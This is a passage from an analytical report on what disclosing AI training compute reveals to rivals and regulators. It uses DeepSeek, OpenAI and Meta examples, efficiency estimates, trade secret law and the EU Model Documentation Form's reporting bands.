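There is no particular evidence that DeepSeek did either. Amodei took no position on reports that it had distilled Western models. Distillation would also make V3 look more efficient than DeepSeek's methods were.

### The market's reading

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025. Fortune (2025) put the loss at roughly $600 billion in market value and attributed the wider fall in technology shares to DeepSeek's surprise success. NBC DFW reported that it was the largest one-day loss of value ever for an American company. Investors seem to have reasoned that if a leading model could cost $6 million, the industry would need far fewer chips.

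That reasoning compares the cost of one training run with a company's whole budget. DeepSeek had stated that its total left out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America nonetheless called the figure "misleading" because of those omissions. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. If so, the cluster that trained V3 was 4% of them. He estimated that the major American companies had only two or three times as many chips, so DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from theirs.

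Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling. In his view, companies respond to cheaper training by building better models for the same money, so an efficiency gain does not reduce demand for chips.

It is also unclear how much of the fall the cost figure caused, since it had been public for about a month when the shares dropped. R1, which DeepSeek had released the week before, and DeepSeek's app were newer. NBC DFW said the app's rise to the top of Apple's App Store had "roiled U.S. markets". R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and Amodei suspected that it drew so much attention partly because users could read its reasoning. Investors may have been reacting as much to a Chinese competitor's capability as to its low costs.

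DeepSeek's next major release, V4, had no such effect when it came out about 15 months later. Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% that day, according to the newsletter article *DeepSeek-V4: A Need for Reassessment*. Many other things move Nvidia's shares, but the contrast suggests that surprise contributed a lot to the shock of January 2025.

The V3 case also cannot show how much a rival laboratory would have learned from the compute figure alone, because DeepSeek published its methods along with its numbers. The report describes how V3 compresses the stored information it needs for attention, how it spreads work evenly among its experts without harming performance, and how DeepSeek trained in 8-bit numbers and kept communication between chips from slowing the run. It includes experiments that measure the gain from some of these methods. Amodei expected American companies to adopt any of the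 innovations they had not already found, and they could have done so without knowing how much compute V3 used.

### Later models from DeepSeek

DeepSeek has since disclosed less about cost. The V3 report gave chip-hours in its first paragraph, but *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) gives neither chip-hours nor a price in its abstract, introduction or account of pretraining. It does give active parameters and tokens, which are enough to calculate compute.

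| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 64.4 |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 68.3 |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 73.5 |

V4-Flash beat V3 with three quarters of the compute. Because DeepSeek trained the two V4 models in largely the same way, a rival can also compare them to estimate how much DeepSeek's scores rise with compute, without relying on data from other companies. On the log-odds scale that Mertens and colleagues use, V4-Pro scored 0.26 higher than V4-Flash with 3.9 times the compute. That is a rise of 0.45 for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with their average of 0.789 across developers. At DeepSeek's rate, both V4 models are about 3.4 times as efficient as V3, a gain of roughly 2.5x a year.

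That rate relies on a single benchmark, which is weak evidence, and DeepSeek changed its testing software between the two reports. On a test of factual recall, V4-Pro scored 55.2 and V4-Flash scored 30.1, so the slope would have been much steeper there. Still, a rival could produce an efficiency figure in a few minutes, even though DeepSeek disclosed none.

The newest model's efficiency is harder to estimate because the model has two active parameter counts, 8 billion when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes an answer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) reports 45 trillion training tokens and a base model comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. Training requires a prediction for every token, so 16 billion is probably the right count. It gives 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of V4-Pro's total, for an efficiency gain of about 2.2x. A rival who used 8 billion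 would get 4.5x. DeepSeek's summary says that the model matches V4-Pro with a quarter of the active parameters, which fits neither count, since 8 billion is about a sixth of V4-Pro's 49 billion and 16 billion is about a third.

### Figures without the recipe

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the chip-hours used to train it but, unlike DeepSeek with V3, not the details of the training. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 per chip-hour, the 2.1 million hours would have cost $4.2 million, less than V3. At the 35% utilization Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, training would have taken about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 80% of V3's total.

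Whether that makes OpenAI's methods more efficient than DeepSeek's were depends on how long the model reasons before answering. On MMLU, gpt-oss-120b scores 85.9 at its low reasoning setting and 90.0 at its high one, while V3's chat model scores 88.5, so OpenAI looks ahead at the high setting and possibly behind at the low one. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b leads at both settings, with 67.1 and 80.1 against 59.1. The utilization is also a guess, and if it was really 20%, the compute would be little more than half as large.

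In April 2026, Meta published a compute ratio but no training total for Muse Spark. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that Meta rebuilt its pretraining over nine months and could now match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the training compute. To measure this, Meta trained a series of small models with the new recipe, fitted a scaling law to them, and compared the FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta also did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods.

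In one respect, Meta revealed more than a compute total would have, because it gave the compute multiplier directly, from its own controlled experiments. With only a total, a rival would have to build a baseline and estimate the efficiency. Because Meta released Llama 4 Maverick's weights, a rival can test the model and measure how far it lies from the rival's own scaling curve. Multiplying that gap by 10 then gives a rough lower limit on the efficiency of Meta's new methods.

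The ratio describes the compute needed to match Maverick, a weaker model than Muse Spark, so it can't be used to calculate how much compute Muse Spark used. It also doesn't show whether the gain came from architecture, optimization or data, all of which Meta says it improved. Because Meta extrapolated from small models, the multiplier may be different at full scale.

How impressive 10x is also depends on the baseline. Maverick was about a year old, so Meta's gain was well above Amodei's 4x a year but in line with the 10x that Epoch AI settled on in its February review. If Maverick was inefficient for its time, part of the gain was only catching up. Meta also says that Muse Spark is significantly more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison". That comparison excludes companies that keep their base models private, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their best ones.

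Some press reports misstated what the ratio measured. Fortune (2026) repeated it accurately, crediting the changes to architecture, optimization and data, but VentureBeat attributed it to "thought compression", a technique in which Meta penalizes the model during reinforcement learning for thinking too long. That technique reduces the compute Muse Spark uses to answer a question, while the tenfold saving was in pretraining compute.

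## What a rival can do with the estimate

Suppose a rival estimates that a developer's methods are three times as efficient as its own. The rival still cannot train a model more cheaply, because it knows the size of the advantage but not the methods behind it. But the estimate could influence what the rival looks for, how much it spends on the search and which competitors it worries about. A government could also use the estimate to judge whether restrictions on chip exports are working.

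### Proof that a gain is possible

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough convinces others that they can do the same, so they try harder. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team's version scored 80.3% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, against 90.2% for the original, and may have used half the compute. Several labs also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports, from word of mouth, that Anthropic did so in about two weeks.

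Neither case shows that an efficiency figure would have the same effect. In both, rivals could see a striking new ability, and the academic team also knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. An efficiency multiplier of 3 gives rivals neither kind of clue. DeepSeek-V3 is the closest case involving efficiency, but DeepSeek also published its methods.

In theory, the signal alone can matter. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that warns others about a dangerous capability. The warning reveals the lab's research progress, which may lead a competitor to make its next investment sooner. The same could happen with a compute total that revealed an unexpected lead in efficiency.

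### How much to spend looking for the method

A rival deciding how much to spend on a search could use a simple formula:

maximum search budget = q × s × B × (1 − 1/m)

If a rival plans to spend B on its next training run and finds a method with the compute multiplier m it hopes for, it saves B × (1 − 1/m). The rival estimates a probability q that such a method exists, and a probability s that its search would succeed if the method exists.

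Suppose B is $1 billion, m is 3 and s is 20%. If the rival thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a 3x method exists, it should spend at most $33 million looking for it. If a disclosure makes the rival certain that the method exists, the limit rises to $133 million. The exact multiplier matters less, since a 10x method would save $900 million, compared with $667 million for a 3x method. The formula leaves out the option of spending the full $1 billion on a better model, which would make a large multiplier more valuable.

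In practice, one noisy estimate would not raise q all the way to 1, because the apparent gain might come from a teacher model or from extra training on the benchmarks, in which case there would be no 3x method to find. An estimated gain near 1x could be just as useful, since it would suggest that the leader's advantage came from compute and that the rival should buy more chips. That may often be the right conclusion, because compute seems to account for 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

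The cost of finding a method is harder to judge. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper used. This table converts some of those estimates to dollars, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 340 trillion operations per second per chip, the rate Meta and DeepSeek achieved.

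| Innovation | Compute in published experiments (FLOP) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $65 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 1.05 × 10²³ | $170,000 |
| DeepSeek's compressed attention | 1.56 × 10²³ | $250,000 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10²³ | $630,000 |
| All 36 together | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | $2.4 million |

The experiments behind all 36 innovations took less than half as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3 once. Half of the innovations would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. But among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the requirement grew by 2.53x a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which would cost about $1.6 million at the same prices.

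These figures greatly understate the cost of a search. Barnett counts only the experiments that researchers reported when they introduced an idea, leaving out earlier failures and later work to check that the idea holds at scale. The figures also exclude salaries and innovations that companies have kept secret. They are closer to what a rival would pay if it already knew which idea to test, which it can't learn from an efficiency ratio.

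Research spending gives a better idea of how much the missing information is worth. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Denain and Wu point out that if most spending goes to exploration, a competitor that learns what works could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. A competitor that learned only the multiplier would still have to do most of the exploration.

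An estimate of algorithmic efficiency would also not show a rival the innovations that raise hardware utilization, though these can save a great deal of money. In Barnett's catalogue, 13 of the 36 innovations are of this kind. They do the same mathematics in a way that suits the hardware better, for example by dividing a model among more chips.

### Catching up by other routes

A developer with little compute can try to catch up without estimating anyone's efficiency. Epoch AI considers three ways to do so: inventing better methods than the leaders, copying the leaders' innovations, and training on the outputs of their models. It asks whether each could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

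The companies with the most compute probably have an advantage in inventing better methods, because they can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. They and companies with less compute can copy each other's methods, but even a company that could copy an innovation instantly would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it.

Training on a leader's outputs looks more promising. DeepSeek transferred much of its R1 model's reasoning ability to smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. One with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 71.5%. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to over 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI guesses that this method can narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold but not close it. The evidence is patchy, and the gains vary a lot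 between benchmarks. A rival needs access to the leader's model to use this method, and the leader can't prevent that access by hiding its training compute.

Even if a rival found the leader's method, it might not overtake the leader. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argue that when everyone shares an efficiency gain, more developers can reach a given level of capability, but those with the most compute can also reach a higher level. If two companies have equal compute, however, a secret 3x method could account for one company's entire lead. The leader is therefore most at risk from competitors about its own size, which are also best able to fund the search for its method.

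### Who is ahead, and whether chip restrictions work

Competitors can already see which of two companies has the better model. An efficiency estimate would help them guess which will have the better one next year, when both have more chips. But one pair of compute and capability figures from each company is weak evidence for that guess. As calculated earlier, a developer that is actually a third as efficient as its rival could look more efficient about 30% of the time.

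Learning who is ahead can also change how carefully competitors behave. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* analyses a formal model of states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they turn out to be far apart and more if they turn out to be close. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a repeated laboratory game in which risky moves sped up progress. It found that players who fell behind behaved less safely, so the state that is behind may also be a concern.

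A government that restricts chip exports can use the earlier baseline to estimate roughly how much the restrictions reduce the other side's capability. With k between 0.12 and 0.20, a tenfold cut in compute lowers capability by 0.28 to 0.46 units. The best models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year, so this loss equals 6 to 10 months of progress.

Actual gaps are broadly in line with this. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index in October 2026, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Publications* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. But one index and one data centre are weak evidence about either country's industry as a whole, and the match does not show that export restrictions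 caused the gap.

Compute figures from Chinese developers would help a government only if it could trust them. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one with a tenth of the reported compute. Its developer may have found better methods, in which case the chip restrictions are limiting its hardware but not its research. Barnett expects this to be common, because existing hardware in rival states is probably enough for current algorithmic research. The developer may instead have trained on American models' outputs, in which case the government would need to control access to those models. Or it may have left smuggled chips out of the total to hide them, which would make its methods look more efficient than they are.

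### What outsiders already know

How much a disclosure helps a rival depends on what the rival could have worked out anyway. For example, a rival can estimate a model's size from its price and output speed, which depend partly on size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that these estimates are uncertain by a factor of 2 or more, because price and speed also depend on the hardware and on how the company serves the model.

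Li instead estimates a model's size from its factual knowledge. Better methods can fit more reasoning ability into a small model, but an obscure fact, such as the year a minor journal was founded, takes up space in the model however good the methods are. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and, using 93 models of known size, fitted the share that a model answers correctly to the logarithm of its parameter count. The 90% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) similarly uses memorized passages to find a lower limit on a model's size and to test which of two models is larger.

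To calculate training compute, the outsider needs the number of training tokens as well as the model's size. For mixture-of-experts models, the compute equation uses active parameters, but Li's score tracks total parameters better than active ones.

Estimates from hardware avoid this problem. Epoch AI used satellite images, among other evidence, to estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, that gives a range of 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Mertens and colleagues used a guess of about 4 × 10²⁷ in their regression, which is seven times the top of that range. Even 100,000 chips running at their full 16-bit speed for 165 days could not have performed that many operations, so the guess was probably much too high.

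Outsiders can also estimate how much computing capacity a whole company uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five American developers at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
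| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

A rival can also use financial documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) takes that figure, for the first half of 2026, from the company's filing to go public. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models, and treats this as the company's R&D compute spending. If final training runs took 10% to 23% of that spending, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, they cost roughly $400 million to $900 million in all. A rival would still have to guess how Anthropic divided that money among several models.

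Outsiders can sometimes tell which of two models used more compute without knowing either total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely did use less, although it did better on many tasks, because new reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. An outside analyst had found the kind of multiplier a rival would want and the general method behind it.

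For an individual closed model, the estimates are usually much worse. Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by their 90% intervals, which extend a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Its example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4. Epoch AI marks its figure for Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as low-precision because it imputed the compute from benchmark scores. That also means the figure cannot reveal the model's efficiency.

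The next table combines these errors with the error in the baseline to show the resulting error in an efficiency estimate. It assumes that the two kinds of error are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The middle column uses a factor of 5 for an outsider's baseline error, because nearly all the errors in Epoch AI's held-out test were below that. The last column assumes a leading laboratory could reduce the baseline error to a factor of 2 with its own experiments.

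| What the rival knows about compute | Error in efficiency, outsider | Error in efficiency, leading laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 5x | 2x |
| "Confident" estimate | 7x | 4x |
| "Likely" estimate | 17x | 11x |
| "Speculative" estimate | 44x | 33x |

An exact compute total adds little to a rival's estimate unless that estimate is speculative, in which case it adds a lot. The total is also more useful to a laboratory with a good baseline, the kind of competitor a developer has most reason to worry about.

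A researcher who moves to a competitor could reveal far more than any of these figures. Someone who worked on the training run may know the total compute, the methods, and which experiments failed.

### Whether a compute total could be a trade secret

American trade secret law protects much more than formulas and code. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, gives two general requirements for a trade secret, though the details vary by jurisdiction. The company must protect the information and the public must not already know it, and the information must be commercially valuable because it is secret. Hattingh lists compute among the kinds of information that could qualify, along with architecture, training data and knowledge of what does not work.

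An unpublished compute total could probably meet the secrecy requirement if the company restricted access to it. Outside estimates would not obviously defeat the claim, since an estimate that could be off by a factor of 10 or more doesn't reveal the actual figure. Commercial value is harder to establish. The company could argue that competitors would learn from the total how large its lead is and how much to spend on closing it. A regulator could reply that the total reveals no method, and that Meta published its total for Llama 3.1 405B. The company's argument is strongest for a new model whose efficiency would surprise competitors, and it weakens as the model ages.

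Courts often decide whether a figure is a trade secret only when someone challenges the claim, so a company has an incentive to make the claim whenever it can argue for it. Hattingh criticized four state transparency bills for letting developers remove supposed trade secrets from published safety documents without a clear procedure for contesting the removals. He proposed such a procedure, and an exception for information the public needs to understand catastrophic risks. A single compute total might not qualify for that exception, since it is weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

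If a total did qualify, a law that forced its publication could be a taking of private property under the Fifth Amendment. Much would depend on what the company had reason to expect when it submitted the figure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency would be taking Monsanto's property if it published pesticide data the company had submitted under a promise of secrecy. The agency could still publish the data, but Monsanto could seek compensation. Data that Monsanto submitted later, when the law no longer made that promise, had no such protection. A regulator that promises to keep compute totals confidential may therefore owe compensation if it publishes them.

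### Why regulators want the same figures

Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capability below the threshold, so regulators have to lower it to keep covering equally capable models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes this point about a possible international ban on training above a threshold, and cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

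A range this wide is of little use for setting a rule. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would need to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years at the low rate, and to 2.8 × 10²¹ at the high one. A regulator that assumed the low rate when the high one was correct would leave the threshold 400 times too high. One that made the opposite mistake would burden hundreds of small projects that posed no comparable risk. Compute-capability pairs from the leading developers would narrow the range, because the regulator could measure each company's progress directly.

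Barnett recommends that governments require developers to report their models' capabilities and their stocks of hardware. He does not ask for the training compute of each model, but a regulator would also need that to calculate efficiency.

If a typical developer needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a dangerous capability and the most efficient one needs a fifth of that, a threshold based on the industry average would miss the most efficient developer. The regulator therefore has to know how far ahead that developer is, which is also what its competitors would most like to know.

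## Whether ranges and bands reduce the leak

A developer can report a band, a range that contains the true figure, instead of the exact figure. Meta, for example, could have reported "between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP" for Llama 3.1 405B instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵. A band makes a rival's efficiency estimate worse only if the band is wide compared with the other errors in that estimate. A band also doesn't help if the rival can work out the compute from other figures the developer has reported.

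### How much error a band adds

Suppose a rival knows only the band that a model's training compute falls in, and considers every position in the band equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The rival's best guess is the middle of the band on that scale. If the band is w decades (factors of ten) wide, the squared error of this guess averages w²/12, so the typical error is w/√12. For a one-decade band, this is 0.29 decades, or a factor of 1.9.

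The rival's efficiency estimate already has an error from the baseline and the benchmark scores. Call it s, also in decades. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

total error = √(s² + w²/12)

| Rival's own error, s | Exact figure | Band of 0.3 decades | Band of one decade | Band of two decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3x | 1.4x | 2.0x | 3.9x |
| 0.3 | 2.0x | 2.1x | 2.6x | 4.5x |
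| 0.63 | 4.3x | 4.3x | 4.9x | 7.2x |

These errors are standard deviations, so they look smaller than the 90% ranges in the previous section. The 2x baseline error assumed there for a leading laboratory corresponds to an s of about 0.18, so the first row describes an exceptionally well-informed rival. The last row uses the spread among models that Mertens and colleagues found, and applies to someone judging a developer's usual efficiency from a single model.

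A one-decade band hinders the best-informed rival most. If a developer's true advantage is 3x, a rival with an s of 0.1 would typically estimate it at 2.4x to 3.8x from an exact figure, but at 1.5x to 6x from the band. The band makes little difference to the rival in the last row. A band only 0.3 decades wide, a factor of 2, protects the developer from almost no rivals.

Bands do more to hide how fast a developer is improving. When a rival compares two models from one developer, many of the baseline errors cancel, but the errors from the two bands do not. The error in the ratio is

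√(2s²(1 − ρ) + w²/6)

where ρ is the correlation between the baseline errors. With s at 0.3 and ρ at 0.8, exact figures would give the ratio to within a factor of 1.5, and one-decade bands to within 2.8. This assumes that the rival has no other information about how much the developer's compute grew between the two models.

### When outsiders already have an estimate

Rivals usually have some idea of a model's compute before the developer reports anything. Information theory measures what they learn from a report in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers seemed equally likely. On average, a band gives

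−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits

where pᵢ is the probability that the rival gave to band i beforehand.

A rival might estimate the compute with a typical error of 0.3 decades, normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. If the estimate is in the middle of a one-decade band, the rival assigns that band a 90.4% chance and each of its neighbours 4.8%. The developer's report of the band then gives the rival 0.55 bits of information on average. If the estimate is on the edge between two bands, each has a chance of about 50% and the report gives 1 bit. A figure with two significant digits would give about 6.5 bits, though much of that detail would be too fine for a rival with an imperfect baseline to use.

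Estimates that Epoch AI grades "Confident" have an error of about 0.3 decades. The next table extends the calculation to Epoch AI's weaker grades, with the estimate in the middle of a one-decade band. The last column applies when the developer reports the band the rival expected.

| Outsiders' estimate of compute | Typical error before the report | Average information in the band | Typical error after the report |
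|---|---|---|---|
| "Confident" | 2.0x | 0.55 bits | 1.7x |
| "Likely" | 4.1x | 1.5 bits | 1.9x |
| "Speculative" | 8.1x | 2.0 bits | 1.9x |

For a model whose training compute is known only from a speculative estimate, a one-decade band reveals most of what an exact figure would. A rival with an s of 0.3 could estimate efficiency to within a factor of 9 before any disclosure, 2.6 with the band and 2.0 with the exact total. Publishing a band therefore gives a developer some protection compared with publishing the exact figure, but it reveals much more than publishing nothing, especially if the developer has kept its compute well hidden.

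A band also can't hide what outsiders have already worked out. If the best-informed rival already knows the compute to within 0.3 decades, its error is at most √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32 decades, which is a factor of 2.1. The first table gives an error of 3.9x for this rival with a two-decade band. Widening the band from two decades to three would not raise the 2.1x limit.

### Edges, repeated reports and known growth

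A rival can often narrow a band by combining it with something else the developer has disclosed. For example, Amodei's rough range for the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 0.65 orders of magnitude wide, and a rival could use his argument about DeepSeek to narrow it to 0.35.

Ranges reveal more when a developer reports them for a series of models. Suppose a developer reports 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP for one model and 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ for the next, and a rival knows from the developer's chip purchases that compute grew fourfold. The first model must have used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the second to reach 10²⁶. The second must have used less than 4 × 10²⁶, because the first used less than 10²⁶. Each range has narrowed from 1 order of magnitude to about 0.6.

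A third model, again with four times the compute, narrows the range further:

| Bands reported for the three models, by lower edge | Compute of the first model (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵, 10²⁵, 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁵, 10²⁶, 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁵, 10²⁶, 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ |

The rival now knows the first model's compute to within 0.4 decades at worst, with a typical error of 1.3x, and can multiply by 4 and 16 to get the compute of the other two models. In practice it would not know the growth so exactly, and any error in the growth figure would make the limits uncertain by a similar amount.

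Repeating a report about the same model reveals nothing new if the band edges stay the same. If two authorities use different edges, a reader who sees both reports can narrow the value to the overlap. For example, 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ overlap from 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵, about half a decade. Randomly placed bands have the same weakness. If a developer drew a new random band of width w for each of n reports on one model, the overlap would average 2w/(n + 1), so three one-decade bands would also leave half a decade on average.

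### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The European Union gives different authorities different levels of precision. Its code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, dated 10 July 2025, includes a *Model Documentation Form* in its transparency chapter (AGORA, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, 2025). Developers that sign the code commit to documenting the information in the form. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, can request the most precise version. National authorities, which supervise AI products in each member state, can obtain a less precise one through the AI Office.

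| Field | Version for the AI Office | Version for national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Size of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and chip-days by type of chip | Under 1 month, 1–3, 3–6 or over 6 months |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges |
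| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures |
| Compute for a benchmark task after training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures |

The compute figure the AI Office receives is effectively exact, because rounding to two significant figures leaves at most about 0.04 orders of magnitude of uncertainty, far less than the error in any rival's baseline. The AI Office can also estimate utilization from the chip-days.

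In the national authorities' version, developers report compute only as an order of magnitude, but three other fields in that column are precise enough to let a reader work it out. The order of magnitude alone would narrow compute to a roughly tenfold range, although the form does not specify whether developers should round to the nearest power of ten or always round down.

### Recovering the compute from other fields

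The last field in the table covers inference, the computation a model does when someone uses it. The form's example of a benchmark task is generating 100,000 tokens. Suppose that a developer reports 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for this task and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens. A reader could then estimate training compute in three steps:

1. Divide 2.0 × 10¹⁶ by 100,000 to get 2.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP per generated token.
2. Divide by the two operations that each active parameter takes, which gives about 10¹¹ active parameters.
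3. Multiply 6 × active parameters × training tokens to get 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A token count rounded to one significant figure, such as "2 × 10¹³", could mean 1.5 × 10¹³ to 2.5 × 10¹³ tokens. That puts the compute between 0.9 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range of only 0.22 decades. The typical error is a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.9 for a one-decade band. A first digit of 2 gives the widest range. Reporting 9 × 10¹³ tokens would narrow it to about 0.05 decades.

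The best-informed rival in the first table, with an s of 0.1, would have an efficiency error of 1.3x with either this range or an exact compute figure, so the band on compute would provide almost no protection.

This calculation is inferred from the form's fields and the usual arithmetic of transformers, and a completed form could differ from it. The rule of two operations per parameter leaves out attention, which matters if the model generates all 100,000 tokens as one text. In a model with the same width and number of layers (126) as Llama 3.1 405B, attention would then add about 50% to the operation count on average, and ignoring it would lead a reader to overestimate the active parameters by that much. The form requires a description of the task, so the reader may be able to correct for this. A developer could also choose a different task.

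The data field gives the dataset's size, so it leaves out repeated passes. In the example, four passes would raise the compute to 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and reinforcement learning would add more. A developer that trains a model on images and video may also report some of the data as a number of images or hours, and the reader would have to guess how many tokens those became.

The range of 0.9 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore allows for rounding but not for these other unknowns. If the unknowns typically caused an error of a factor of 2, the calculation alone would be about as imprecise as a one-decade band. Combining the two would still reduce the error to about 1.7x or less, as in the "Confident" row above.

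A reader can use reported energy as a rough check on training compute. Suppose the developer reports 14,000 megawatt-hours for training, and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. At 340 trillion operations a second, the rate that Meta and DeepSeek achieved, a chip performs about 2.4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. If the true figure is between half and one and a half times that, the compute was between 6 × 10²⁴ and 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This range is also narrower than the one-decade band, and it includes the compute used for any repeated passes through the data.

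The range for training time also becomes more informative. Using 14,000 megawatt-hours over one to three months takes an average of 6 to 19 megawatts, enough to power roughly 4,600 to 13,700 such chips. The national version has no field for the number of chips, but its reader could estimate that number this way.

A rival has no right to see any of these fields. According to the *Transparency Chapter*, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items strictly necessary for the authority's work. Recipients must keep trade secrets confidential and secure the information with adequate cybersecurity. A national authority might therefore receive the order of magnitude of the compute but neither the token count nor the inference figure, and the band would still hide the exact figure. The weakness would matter if someone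 leaked or stole a fuller set of answers.

Companies that build products on a model receive less information, but developers must supply it without waiting for a request from the AI Office. This information includes the range for total parameters, such as 100 billion to 500 billion, but not training compute or data size. A competitor that wanted to build on the model might qualify to receive it, subject to the same confidentiality rules. Each range spans a factor of about 2 to 10, apart from the lowest and the open-ended highest. Because the ranges are for total parameters, they are a poor guide to compute for a mixture-of-experts model.

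### Public ranges for training data

The EU also requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. For text, the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has three options: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000, and the top one has no upper limit.

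The European Commission describes these as "three very broad ranges" and presents them as part of a balance between transparency and trade secrets. The Commission mainly wanted to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and for that purpose the sources of the data matter more than its exact size. The template therefore has no field for training compute and does not require the exact mix of data sources.

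OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) places the model in the top band. A rival would have expected this, since DeepSeek had already trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If the rival had guessed 30 trillion tokens, with a typical error of about a factor of two, it would have given the top band a 94% chance beforehand, and the summary would have given it less than a tenth of a bit of information. OpenAI also published a summary for GPT-5.5, dated 29 July 2026. If both models are in the top band, comparing the two summaries reveals nothing about how much the training data grew.

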